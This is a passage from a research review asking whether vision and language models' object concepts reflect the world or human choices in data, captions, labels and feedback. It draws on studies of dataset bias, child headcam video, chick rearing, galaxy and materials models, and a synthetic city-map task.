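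Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ in content far less than earlier results suggested, but 47% is probably an underestimate. Three groups can capture only the broadest themes, and even ten, the most they tried, are coarse. If one collection showed more mugs and another more teacups, the method would miss the difference. DINOv2 also learned from similar web images, and they acknowledge that it may not represent differences outside its own training data.

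In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) found a higher figure using a different method. They trained a new classifier on a reduced version of each picture.

| What the classifier received | Correct source |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| A map of what each region shows | 69.8% |
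| A machine-written caption | 63.8% (short), 66.1% (long) |
| Names and positions of objects | 61.9% |
| One average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the most useful row here because text can't contain traces of resizing. A captioning model might describe a small, blurry picture more vaguely, so size could still have some influence. But this seems unlikely to account for a score of 64% to 66%, and the true difference in content is probably between that and the 47% from grouping.

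Networks trained on different collections may still learn similar object concepts. One trained on product photos and another trained on street scenes might both represent cups as similar to bowls. The identification tests show that each collection has its own bias, as the data explanation requires, but they don't measure how much that bias shapes object concepts.

### What a larger and more varied collection can average out

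Mixing collections should help if each has its own slant. Liu and He trained self-supervised networks on six collections separately and on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures. Each network did best on its own collection, but the mixture had the lowest average error, 1.87 compared with 1.91 for the best single collection and 2.25 for the worst. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from using more data. Going up to 100 billion image-text pairs improved results little on common Western-centred tests, but more on tests of cultural diversity, because the extra data covered more rare things.

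Mixing pictures from several sources can correct biases that cancel out, but not a bias that all the sources share. In an invented example, suppose that 20% of all cups are outdoors, and that outdoor cups appear in 40% of the cup pictures on a holiday site, none on an online shop and 20% on a recipe site. In an equal mixture of the three, 20% of the cups are outdoors, which is right. Now suppose that half of all cups are upside down in cupboards and on draining racks, but 98% of the cups pictured on each site are the right way up. The mixture will also have 98% of cups the right way up, instead of half.

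Combining the three English-language collections that Basu and colleagues studied would barely change the geographic balance, because 12 of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three. Adding another language would change it. Among LAION pictures whose captions gave a location, 26.4% of those with Spanish captions were from South America, compared with 1.8% of those with English captions.

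Similarity between collections is therefore not evidence that they are accurate. DataComp and LAION are among the hardest to tell apart, but both come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and were filtered with CLIP.

Mixing photographs from different sources helps least with habits that nearly all photographers share, such as centring the object, showing its most recognisable side and not photographing the cup in the sink. Some of what photographs share comes from the world, such as chairs standing on their legs because of gravity. Adding more photographs can't separate these regularities from photographers' habits, because someone composed each picture. Video from a head-worn camera is more informative about the difference, since the wearer isn't choosing views to make a good picture.

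## How do captions, labels and category lists shape object concepts?

People also influence training data through words. Two people can caption the same photograph of a cup differently, file it under different categories, or disagree about which other objects the cup resembles. Researchers can therefore keep the photographs the same, change the words, and check whether a model's concepts change too.

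### What captions leave out

People seldom write that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it, but they are more likely to mention that one is green. Reporting bias is this gap between how often something is true and how often people mention it. A model trained only on word counts could wrongly learn that most bananas are green. Similarly, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe".

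People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but images largely make up for the omission. A model that learns "black" from captions about black shoes can recognise a black horse, and it can learn "yellow" the same way. Kamath and colleagues therefore left colour out of their study and looked at position, number, absence and time. These are harder to learn from a few examples, because the same word can apply to scenes that look nothing alike, such as "before a game" and "before an exam".

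Researchers searched two billion LAION captions for words such as "right of", then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many described something visible in the picture. They estimated that 1.7% of captions give the number of things in the picture and 0.2% place the scene before or after some event. About 0.1% describe where one thing is relative to another, and another 0.1% mention what is absent. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

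Kamath and colleagues are cautious about these counts. A keyword search also finds phrases such as "right of way" and may miss other ways of expressing position. A model also might not need many examples. Nobody checked the raw count for "black" against the pictures, so the real contrast may be smaller.

To see how much people's descriptions could change, the researchers had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets. COCO's instructions tell people not to describe the past or future, while those of LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo ask for the number and position of objects. The researchers' own instructions asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions included each kind.

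| Captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can therefore describe the same scene very differently, which must be true for the data explanation to hold. Models also do badly on what captions leave out. For example, when several versions of CLIP had to choose among four captions saying that an object was *not* a certain colour or shape, they were right 11.5% to 13.2% of the time. This is about half the rate expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Larger models and more data helped with counting, but not with position or time.

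These failures can be reduced. Several later models scored above 90% on position, though their makers did not disclose the training data. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. It answered 54.4% of counting questions correctly when 39% of the examples involved counting, and 50.7% when about 7% did.

The results fit the theorem by Cai and colleagues that a network trained on images and captions together keeps only what the captions reliably describe. But they are weaker evidence about object concepts, because a model that cannot determine whether a cup is left of a bowl may still represent cups and bowls as similar.

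A model's language habits can also override what it has recognised in a picture. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, give the example of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. A model asked what the women are playing may answer "volleyball", the likelier word in that sentence. When the small model Gemma 3 4B stuck to the wrong answer it had given from the text alone, it still recognised the right thing in the picture 93% of the time, but rejected the misleading alternative only 16% of the time. A test based on a model's answers may therefore measure its language habits more than its concept of what it sees.

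### What text carries without pictures

Text-only models show how much of a concept people's descriptions contain. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Seven rating scales covered properties such as pleasantness and size, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another.

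GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had learned only from text, reached that standard in 6 of 14 comparisons on the first group of scales, none of the 12 for the senses and none of the 10 for action. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, did better than their text-only predecessors mainly on scales related to vision. How strongly a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, so this doesn't prove that the images caused the improvement.

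The poor results on action have two possible explanations. People may seldom describe how they move when they use a cup, which would be reporting bias, or they may learn these movements mostly by doing them. With reporting bias, a model would form a different concept if people described the movements more often. But if people learn the movements mostly by doing them, text alone would not be enough, however much of it there was.

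Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave a text model, Llama 3 70B, definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal list of numbers as it predicted the word being defined. After 24 worked examples, these lists placed 90.6% of objects in the right THINGS category, compared with 77.9% for FastText's word vectors. With more examples, the lists also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, against a noise ceiling of 67.7%.

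The model did worst when people had based their choices on colour or texture. But it could recover some physical properties from text, such as how fast different animals are. Its predictions correlated above 0.5 with human ratings for 48 of 52 category-property pairs. As with ChatGPT-3.5, definitions that name an object's category may have inflated the category score.

Text models that were better at naming things from definitions also had more similar concepts, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues connect to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But all these models learned from human writing, so they could have converged on how people describe the world. The missing colours and textures fit the data explanation, but they could also fit the world explanation if text carries too little information about them.

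### A category list taken from a dictionary

A caption can mention anything, whereas a category label has to come from a list. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, searched the web for pictures of each one, and asked online workers whether each picture matched its category. The workers didn't choose the best label for a picture from the 1,000 categories.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) points out that an ImageNet label often reflects the search that found the picture. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a hooded sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet categories. A network trained on such a label learns to treat everything but the mouse as background.

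Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed more than one category, and 3.8% showed none. Such figures depend on the labelling procedure. In an earlier project called ReaL, raters judged only categories that models had proposed. They accepted none of these for 6% of the pictures, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), but some of those pictures may have shown a category that no model had proposed.

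The annotators also had to settle questions they could not answer from the pictures, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. At first they labelled every object they could find, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues switched to objects that stand out at first sight. The researchers warn that the annotators were all European, which may have affected how they interpreted some concepts.

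With the corrected labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on labelled pictures and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models. The new scoring accepts any valid label, which should help both kinds of model. The smaller gain for the label-trained networks suggests that they had learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns as well as its objects, so the corrections helped them less.

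### The same pictures with different labels

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested the effect of labels more directly by training identical networks on the same million or so ImageNet pictures and changing only the categories.

1. Run the pictures through an existing network, such as CLIP, and find the directions along which its representations vary most.
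2. Split the pictures in half along the strongest direction to make two classes. Splitting them along the next direction as well makes four, and so on up to 64.
3. Train a new network from scratch to predict these classes, and an otherwise identical one to predict ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
4. Compare each network's similarity table for the THINGS objects with the human one.

Training on eight broad classes produced more human-like concepts than training on 1,000 narrow ones. The eight-class network's concepts were closer to people's for 82% of the objects, and they matched the human data better than those of CLIP or DINOv3. When Mehta and Bonner trained a network on broad classes with only 10,000 pictures, it still matched the human data better than the 1,000-class network trained on all the pictures.

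A likely reason is that standard training on 1,000 categories penalizes a network as much for confusing two breeds of terrier as for confusing a terrier with a teapot. The labels therefore provide no direct training signal to place dogs near other animals, while broad classes do.

The classes from CLIP could have carried human language into the new network, but Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, sorting things by whether they are natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. These classes also gave a better match to human judgments than the 1,000 categories, though not quite as good as CLIP's classes. Classes derived from the label-free DINOv3 showed broadly similar trends. Classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and colour layout, did much worse, and networks trained on them resembled activity in the brain's higher visual areas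 less than untrained networks did.

This is strong evidence that labels can reorganise a network's concepts while the pictures stay the same, but weaker evidence about fine distinctions, because most pairs of THINGS objects come from different categories. A network that cleanly separates animals, food and vehicles will score well even if it confuses cups with mugs. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a network can't learn to recognise many kinds of object from a handful of broad classes.

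*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) found a similar pattern. A network trained on everyday labels such as "dog" sorted pictures into dogs, artificial things and natural things. A network trained on narrower labels formed no clear hierarchy and predicted human similarity ratings much less well. But in earlier work, a different network trained only on narrow labels had scored about as well as the one trained on everyday labels, so the size of the effect may depend on the network.

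Labels do not fully determine what a network distinguishes, however. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged the categories of CIFAR-10 in pairs, regardless of meaning. A network trained on the merged labels still separated the two original categories in each pair internally, except sometimes when they were similar in meaning. The similarities it learned between categories agreed well with people's judgments.

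These results count against a data explanation in which labels alone create object concepts, since the network learned differences between pictures that weren't marked in its labels. They don't show what would happen to the cups and hats, because a network could distinguish the two and still represent cups as more similar to hats than to bowls.

### Training on human answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of requests with good answers. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models and found that this further training, called instruction tuning, was the strongest predictor of human-like similarity judgments. Larger models and those trained on more text also tended to be more human-like.

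Learning from images did not make the models' similarity judgments more human-like. After Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other properties of the models, it was associated with slightly less human-like judgments. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's improvement on visual scales, but the tasks were different. Studdiford and colleagues gave their models only the names of objects and asked which were most alike, a question people can often answer without thinking about appearance. Their sample also included few multimodal models.

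The researchers stress that their results are correlations. Instruction tuning may have changed the models' concepts, or it may have made the models better at answering the question, since they had to reply with only an item's name. In a few model families with published intermediate versions, human-likeness rose after training on example answers and again after training on preferences between answers. This makes the link to feedback more convincing, but doesn't show whether the models gained better concepts or got better at answering.

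Feedback can also change image models' internal representations directly. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large image model to reproduce the human odd-one-out choices from THINGS and people's uncertainty about them. They used this "teacher" model to pick the odd one out in ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, then trained other image models to reproduce its choices.

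In tests on new human choices among three objects from broadly different categories, a standard label-trained classifier agreed with people 36.1% of the time before this training and 65.7% afterwards. DINOv2's agreement rose from 57.4% to 68.6%. Both ended above the 61.9% agreement between people, which is possible because the models were scored against the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. In the classifier's original representations, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The training moved them closer to other animals.

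The training also made the models much more alike. Models with different objectives had organised the same pictures quite differently, but afterwards they shared much of the human hierarchy. Human feedback can therefore make models converge, so agreement between models trained on it is poor evidence that they learned the same structure from the world.

The training made the models more useful as well as more human-like, which may support the world explanation. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, including datasets of bird and flower types. Arbitrary human similarity judgments would be unlikely to help with so many other tasks. But people also chose the categories in those tests, so part of the benefit may come from learning to group things as the test designers did.

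### What label-free networks find in the pictures

The cleanest way to measure how captions affect human-likeness would be to train networks on the same pictures with and without captions. Studies of human-likeness have instead compared published models, which often differ in their training pictures too.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, removed the names from the human and model similarity tables for the 1,854 THINGS objects. An algorithm then matched objects between the tables using only the pattern of similarities. With the best CLIP models, it matched about 20% of objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance. With label-free models, it did no better than chance on individual objects, though these models formed clusters that resembled broad human categories.

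*Language modulates vision* (2025) reports a similar ranking. CLIP matched human judgments best, followed by ResNet-50, which learned from category labels, and then MoCo, which learned from images alone. CLIP also learned from a different and much larger set of images than ResNet-50, so captions may not be the only reason for its lead.

Labels do not always help, though. Before any training on human judgments, DINOv2 did far better than the label-trained classifier in Muttenthaler and colleagues' test of broad distinctions, where the classifier was barely above chance. Label-trained models did very well, by contrast, when two of the three pictures came from the same category and the third from another, with the best of them agreeing with people 93.7% of the time. They had learned from ImageNet's labels to tell categories apart, but had learned little about how the categories relate.

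This partly conflicts with Takahashi and colleagues' results, in which label-trained models matched broad human categories better than label-free ones did. The two studies measured different things, and Takahashi and colleagues' label-free models included older designs such as SimCLR. Both studies still found some human-like broad structure in networks trained without labels. This structure also overlaps with that of language models. Murphy and Brostow found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.215 for shared neighbours with 23 language models across 161 object categories.

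Captions and labels seem to matter most for matching individual objects and for setting the exact boundaries between categories. Networks can learn some of the broad groups from pictures alone, though people still influence those groups by choosing the pictures.

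## What do models learn from data that people did not compose or label?

Even networks trained without captions or labels usually learn from pictures that people took and selected. Researchers have reduced human influence further by training networks on video that nobody framed, on the view inside a nearly empty chamber, and on physics simulations. They have also compared how different networks represent the same galaxies.

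### Video from a child's head

SAYCam contains about 500 hours of video from cameras that three children, known as S, A and Y, wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The families recorded for an hour or two a week. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) note in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* that the families were encouraged to record one hour at a fixed time and another at a random time, which makes it harder to record only interesting moments.

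Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on each child's video. They cut the video into episodes of just under five minutes and trained the network to predict which episode a frame came from. The idea is that a hand's position changes from second to second, while the room and the things in it change slowly, so a network that learns what stays the same should learn about objects.

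To test what the networks had learned, Orhan and colleagues used about 58,000 frames of child S's video, which people had labelled with 26 categories such as "ball", "car" and "chair". They left each network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the network's output numbers for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. In *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories*, Ren, Scott and colleagues (2021) repeated the test and added another, in which each frame takes the label of the most similar frame.

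| Network | Linear classifier | Most similar frame |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on child S's video | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 53.2% | 72.7% |
| Untrained | 9.4% | 10.0% |

A network trained on video from one child, S, did better than one trained on a large collection of photographs, but it had an advantage because the test frames came from the same child's video. Many frames were also nearly identical. When Ren and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, the ImageNet network's score for the most similar frame fell from 72.7% to 48.1%. Memorising one home can't fully explain the result, though, since Orhan and colleagues found that networks trained on the other two children's video also did well on child S's frames.

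The networks did not always separate an object from its surroundings. When Orhan and colleagues mapped the parts of a picture that led a network to answer "cat", the region was usually larger than the cat. If a network's concept of a cat includes the sofa under it, the concept reflects where cats sit in that home, even though no photographer chose the sofa.

Networks trained on the same child's video can also differ greatly in how easily a classifier can read categories from them, depending on the training method. Shi and colleagues used Toybox, a collection of videos of people handling toys from 12 categories, to test networks trained on child S's video. A linear classifier scored 81.1% with a network trained by DINO, a method that trains a network to represent altered copies of a picture alike, and 33.4% with one trained to fill in hidden parts of a video. On child S's own frames the scores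 were closer, at 72.8% and 58.8%. The video network was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to turn single pictures into motionless clips for it.

### The same toy from different sides

Video provides a series of views of the same object, which a collection of photographs usually doesn't. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps by training contrastive networks on Toybox videos and varying which pictures formed the matched pairs. A linear classifier was then tested on naming the category of toys that had not appeared in training. Guessing would score 8.3%.

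| Pictures matched in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two altered copies of one frame | 46.5% |
| Two frames from the same video of a toy | 73.8% |
| Two frames from any videos of the same toy | 71.9% |
| Frames of two toys in the same category | 69.1% |
| None (ordinary training on category labels) | 73.6% |

Training the network to match two views of one toy giraffe helped it recognise other toy giraffes about as well as training on the word "giraffe" did. This favours the world explanation, because the link between the views is the physical fact that an object in the hand is still the same object a few seconds later. Balestriero and LeCun's main caveat about good views was that somebody has to know which observations belong together. Here, continuous video provides that information.

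People had still shaped the data. Sanyal and colleagues cropped each picture to a box that marked the toy's position. The toys also reflect human concepts, since the designer of a toy giraffe exaggerates whatever makes a giraffe recognisable to a child. This influence extends further in homes, where people made most of what a child sees and arranged it, for example by putting the cups next to the bowls, even though nobody composed the view from the child's head.

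Three homes are also a small sample. Shi and colleagues list newer collections that cover more families, including HomeView (500 hours from 101 infants) and BabyView (433 hours from 28 infants at home and 63 hours from a preschool). But adding families can't average out what all homes share, and mixing photo collections has the same limit.

### What a parent's speech adds

The children's cameras also recorded sound. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, transcribed the speech automatically and paired 266,000 utterances with frames recorded at about the same time. For each child, they trained a separate model to give a frame and its utterance similar representations. They then tested each model by giving it a word and four frames, from which it had to choose the one that showed the thing named, so random guessing would score 25%.

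Across 41 categories, the best models scored 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A. An earlier version of the model was trained on only 61 hours of child S's video, so the new results show that its success did not depend on one unusual family. After watching some of the recordings, Vong and Lake suggest that child A's model did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Replacing the part of the model that processes language made little difference.

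The researchers had already trained the visual network on video alone, and they kept it fixed except for a final linear layer. Speech therefore mainly attached names to distinctions the network already represented. The names came from a parent who said "ball" when a ball was in view, which is a kind of labelling, though much noisier than ImageNet's. These results show that a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn the names, but people still choose which things share a name.

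### Available distinctions and actual groups

Most of these studies score a network with a classifier trained on human labels. A high score shows that some weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation separates the categories, but doesn't show that the network itself groups objects that way.

Suppose a network describes four objects with two numbers, the first for brightness and the second for shape.

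| Object | Brightness | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| White cup | 10 | 1 |
| Black cup | −10 | 1 |
| White hat | 10 | −1 |
| Black hat | −10 | −1 |

A linear classifier trained on the labels "cup" and "hat" will learn from them to ignore the first number and use the second, and it will never make a mistake. But the white cup is at a distance of 2 from the white hat and 20 from the black cup, so sorting the objects by similarity, without labels, would put the white ones in one group and the black ones in another.

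The most-similar-frame test is stricter, because it uses the distances as they are. Clustering is stricter still, because the network has to form the groups before anyone applies a label. Ren and colleagues tested clustering on images from a virtual agent that wandered at random through indoor scenes. For each new image, their network either added the object to an existing cluster or started a new one. They scored how well the clusters matched the objects' true identities, on a scale where random grouping gets about 0 and perfect grouping gets 100.

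| What the clusters should match | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual objects indoors | 78.2 | 79.0 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet categories | 19.0 | 29.7 | 4.6 |

The network grouped different views of one chair almost as well as a network trained with labels. It did much worse at grouping different objects from the same category, even when trained on ImageNet pictures. The label-trained network also did poorly at this, so the categories were hard to recover with or without labels.

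These scores also relied on some human help. For the indoor scenes, the network received an outline of the object along with each image. For each network, Ren and colleagues chose the threshold for starting a new cluster that gave the best match with the correct answers, so the labels partly determined the number of groups.

On the evidence of the two rows, unlabelled experience leads more readily to concepts of individual things than to the categories people put them in. Whether two views show the same chair is a physical fact, and a network can discover it from how views change as a camera moves. No camera movement changes a view of an armchair into a view of a bar stool, so a network can't discover in the same way that both are chairs.

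### One object in an empty chamber

A child's home is full of human choices, so some researchers instead study newborn chicks raised in an almost empty chamber. In these *controlled-rearing* experiments, the researchers control everything the animals see. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks suit this work because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care.

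The chicks hatch in darkness, then spend up to two weeks alone in a chamber with two display walls. Before testing, the only object they see is a virtual one that turns through 60 degrees. Chicks treat the first thing they see much as they would treat their mother, so the researchers test recognition by showing this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour on the other, and measuring where the chick spends its time. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that the chicks recognised the first object from all 11 new viewpoints, even though turning it could change the image more than swapping it for the other object did.

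To give networks the same experience, *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what an agent would see while moving through it. Separate networks learned from each of four conditions, which paired one of two objects with one of two ranges of viewpoints. These networks, and the vision transformers in the 2023 study, also learned features good enough to recognise the objects from new viewpoints.

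Those studies tested what the networks had learned with a classifier trained afterwards, whereas a chick has to act on what it has learned. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) made the comparison fairer by placing artificial agents in the virtual chamber and judging them, like the chicks, by where they went. Most chicks recognised the object from new viewpoints, while the agents tended to recognise it only from familiar ones. The agents also learned by a different method from the networks in the earlier studies, so the change of test alone may not explain the different results. Still, the results are what we would expect if networks can contain information that distinguishes objects without using it to act.

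These experiments remove captions, category lists and nearly all of the human world, but researchers still choose the objects and, for the networks, the training method. The experiments also test whether a chick or network can recognise an object from a new side, which is a large part of having a concept of that object but not all of it. A chick that has seen only one object has had no chance to learn which objects belong together. Chicks also hatch with brains shaped by evolution, so their success doesn't show that visual input alone was enough.

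### Galaxies seen through different instruments

People neither design galaxies nor arrange them for photographs. Astronomers can also check a network's representations of galaxies against measurements of mass and distance, whereas nobody has such measurements for the concept of a cup. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used galaxies to test whether networks converge on physical structure. They compared 11 families of models on images and spectra of galaxies that several instruments had observed. A spectrum records how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength.

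Larger models were generally better at predicting a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation and its redshift, which is a guide to its distance. The models that predicted these properties best also matched other models more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar. This held even between images and spectra, which have very little in common as raw data. Similarity measured by CKA showed no such trend, apart from a borderline result in one comparison.

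*From Plato to Aristotle* gives a reason to be cautious about earlier results of this kind. Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score over many pairs of layers, and the correction itself can remove a trend in CKA. Borrell and colleagues compared a single layer from each model, so this particular objection doesn't apply to their results.

Only two of the 11 model families in the galaxy study learned mainly from astronomical data. The other nine had learned from ordinary images, video or text, so the results are mostly not a test of training without human-made data. To suit those nine families, Borrell and colleagues cut out a small picture around each galaxy and turned the measurements into three-colour images. The study does show that features learned from photographs of things like cups can also organise galaxies by their physical properties. AstroPT, which had learned from galaxy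 images, fitted the same trends as the others and did no better. This somewhat supports the world explanation, because very different training pictures led to comparable results.

Instruments also have selection effects. A telescope can detect a distant galaxy only if the galaxy is very bright, and bright galaxies tend to be massive. A catalogue of detected galaxies therefore makes distance and mass look more closely related than they are. Borrell and colleagues found this relationship in the representations of all their models. However, they found it by fitting predictors to the catalogue, which contains the same bias, so the relationship may come from the catalogue rather than the models. Either way, the catalogue is a biased sample of galaxies even though no photographer chose them, much as photographs of picturesque cows are a biased sample of cows.

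In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) asked whether representations that share neighbours also hold physical information in the same place. They gave 36 models images of the same galaxies from different instruments. In all 139 comparisons, the representations shared more neighbours than expected by chance. They then trained a linear predictor of redshift on images from one telescope and applied it to images from another.

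Duraphe and colleagues scored the predictor with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Within one set of images the average score was 0.50. Across telescopes every score was negative, with a median of −1.43. A predictor can fail even when two representations agree on which galaxies are close together, just as the rule "the top of the map is north" fails on an upside-down town map that still shows the same houses close together. It could also fail because the second telescope shifts every galaxy's representation by the same amount, which a simple correction might fix. The researchers deliberately allowed no correction because they were testing whether the two representations were interchangeable without one.

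After controlling for model family and list length, they also found that larger models did not agree more. This conflicts with the Platonic hypothesis and partly with Borrell and colleagues, who saw agreement rise with size in most families but fall in DINOv3.

Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, interpret the differences between models more favourably, as noise in each model's view of a common structure. If so, combining the models would cancel the noise. Their combination of 22 models' representations outperformed each individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. But combining models would also help if each had captured different facts about galaxies, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were converging.

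### Models of atoms and molecules

Models of matter provide a closer test, because most of them learn from data about matter. Many are *interatomic potentials*, networks that learn from physics simulations instead of human descriptions to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) compared seven of these. The lists of numbers that the models use to represent atoms looked unrelated from one model to another, but became consistent when Li and Walsh described each atom by its similarity to a shared set of reference atoms. Comparing kernels instead of individual numbers uses the same idea.

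Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took the positions of atoms in space as input, and others took a molecule's structure written as a string of letters and symbols. Models with these different inputs had more similar representations than the image and language models in Huh and colleagues' study. The better a model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Accuracy here was measured on a physical quantity, so the result supports the world explanation more directly than agreement about captioned pictures does.

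The same study also contains strong evidence that training data influences models. On materials like those in their training sets, models with different designs that learned from the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design that learned from different datasets. Their training used no captions or human categories, so the choice of which materials to simulate was enough to influence them.

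The pattern reversed for large molecules unlike anything in the training data. On these, the models grouped according to their design, and nearly all of them performed badly while representing almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as the models collapsing onto a shared but incomplete description. A high agreement score can therefore mean that models have found the same structure or that they are missing the same things, and we can tell which only by comparing them with the physical answer.

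Humans influence simulations too, because physicists choose the approximations. Models that learn from the same approximation can share its errors. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, give the example of band gaps, which determine how well a material conducts electricity. The standard simulations underestimate measured band gaps by 30% to 50%, and a predictor trained on the simulated values reproduces the error.

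Stepurko and Laulainen also distinguish between the information a representation contains and the groups it forms, using 154,875 crystals and two interatomic potentials. For most of nine properties, a crystal's nearest neighbours predicted the property almost as well as a much more flexible trained predictor did. Yet the crystals did not form separate clusters according to those properties. A property can change gradually across a representation, with no gap between groups. If cups change gradually into bowls in the same way, a network could place every cup near similar cups, and people might still have to decide which objects count as cups.

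Data on galaxies and crystals can show that networks recover physical regularities without captions, but they contain few examples of object concepts. Anyone with the right instrument can measure mass and energy, but no instrument can determine whether an object is a cup or a mug.

### How much is there before training?

Researchers can remove the influence of training data by testing untrained networks. Any structure in these networks' output comes from their design and from similarities already present in the test images.

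How well an untrained network does varies with the test. In Ren and colleagues' indoor scenes, nearest neighbours in an untrained network gave the right one of 21 categories 28.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% after training without labels. The untrained score is sizeable, but the outlines helped, and some categories may have been much more common than others, which would also raise it. On child S's video, which had no outlines, the untrained network scored only about 10%. Orhan and colleagues also tried a simple hand-designed method that records the directions of edges in a picture, and it generally did poorly too. Recognising everyday objects in ordinary clutter therefore seems to depend mostly on learning.

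Stepurko and Laulainen repeated their tests of crystal properties on networks with random internal values. They found that training helped greatly with band gaps and crystal symmetry, but much less with some other properties. Density, for example, depends largely on which elements a crystal contains, and the trained networks' first layers already held enough of that information to predict it well. Researchers therefore need to compare trained and untrained networks separately for each concept.

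## What changes when the world stays fixed and the training data vary?

Would models have formed the same concepts if people had recorded the same world differently? Park tested a small version of this question with a world that consists only of the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Park used seven tasks to turn these positions into training data, then trained small language models on one task or several.

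The models receive only text, in which each city is identified by a random number. A line of training data might give the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 as 769, in tenths of a degree. The text never includes coordinates, so a model can arrange the cities as they are on the map only by inferring their positions from answers such as this distance.

### One map and seven kinds of question

Park first trained separate models on each task and looked at how their internal representations arranged the cities.

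| Task | What the model has to answer | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Sheets |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline joining several cities? | Sheets |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
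| Inside | Does one city lie within the area enclosed by others? | Diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | Task not learned |

The models represented the same world differently. Among the six tasks that a model could learn without the others, the CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Yet for all six, a weighted sum of the numbers in a city's representation predicted its coordinates almost perfectly. The models had learned where the cities were but organised that information differently, much as a network can encode the difference between cups and hats while grouping both by brightness.

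The models trained on distance were the least like the others, even though the distances between cities determine the whole map except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the difference. This supports the data explanation, because the questions people choose to ask can affect how a model organises the same facts.

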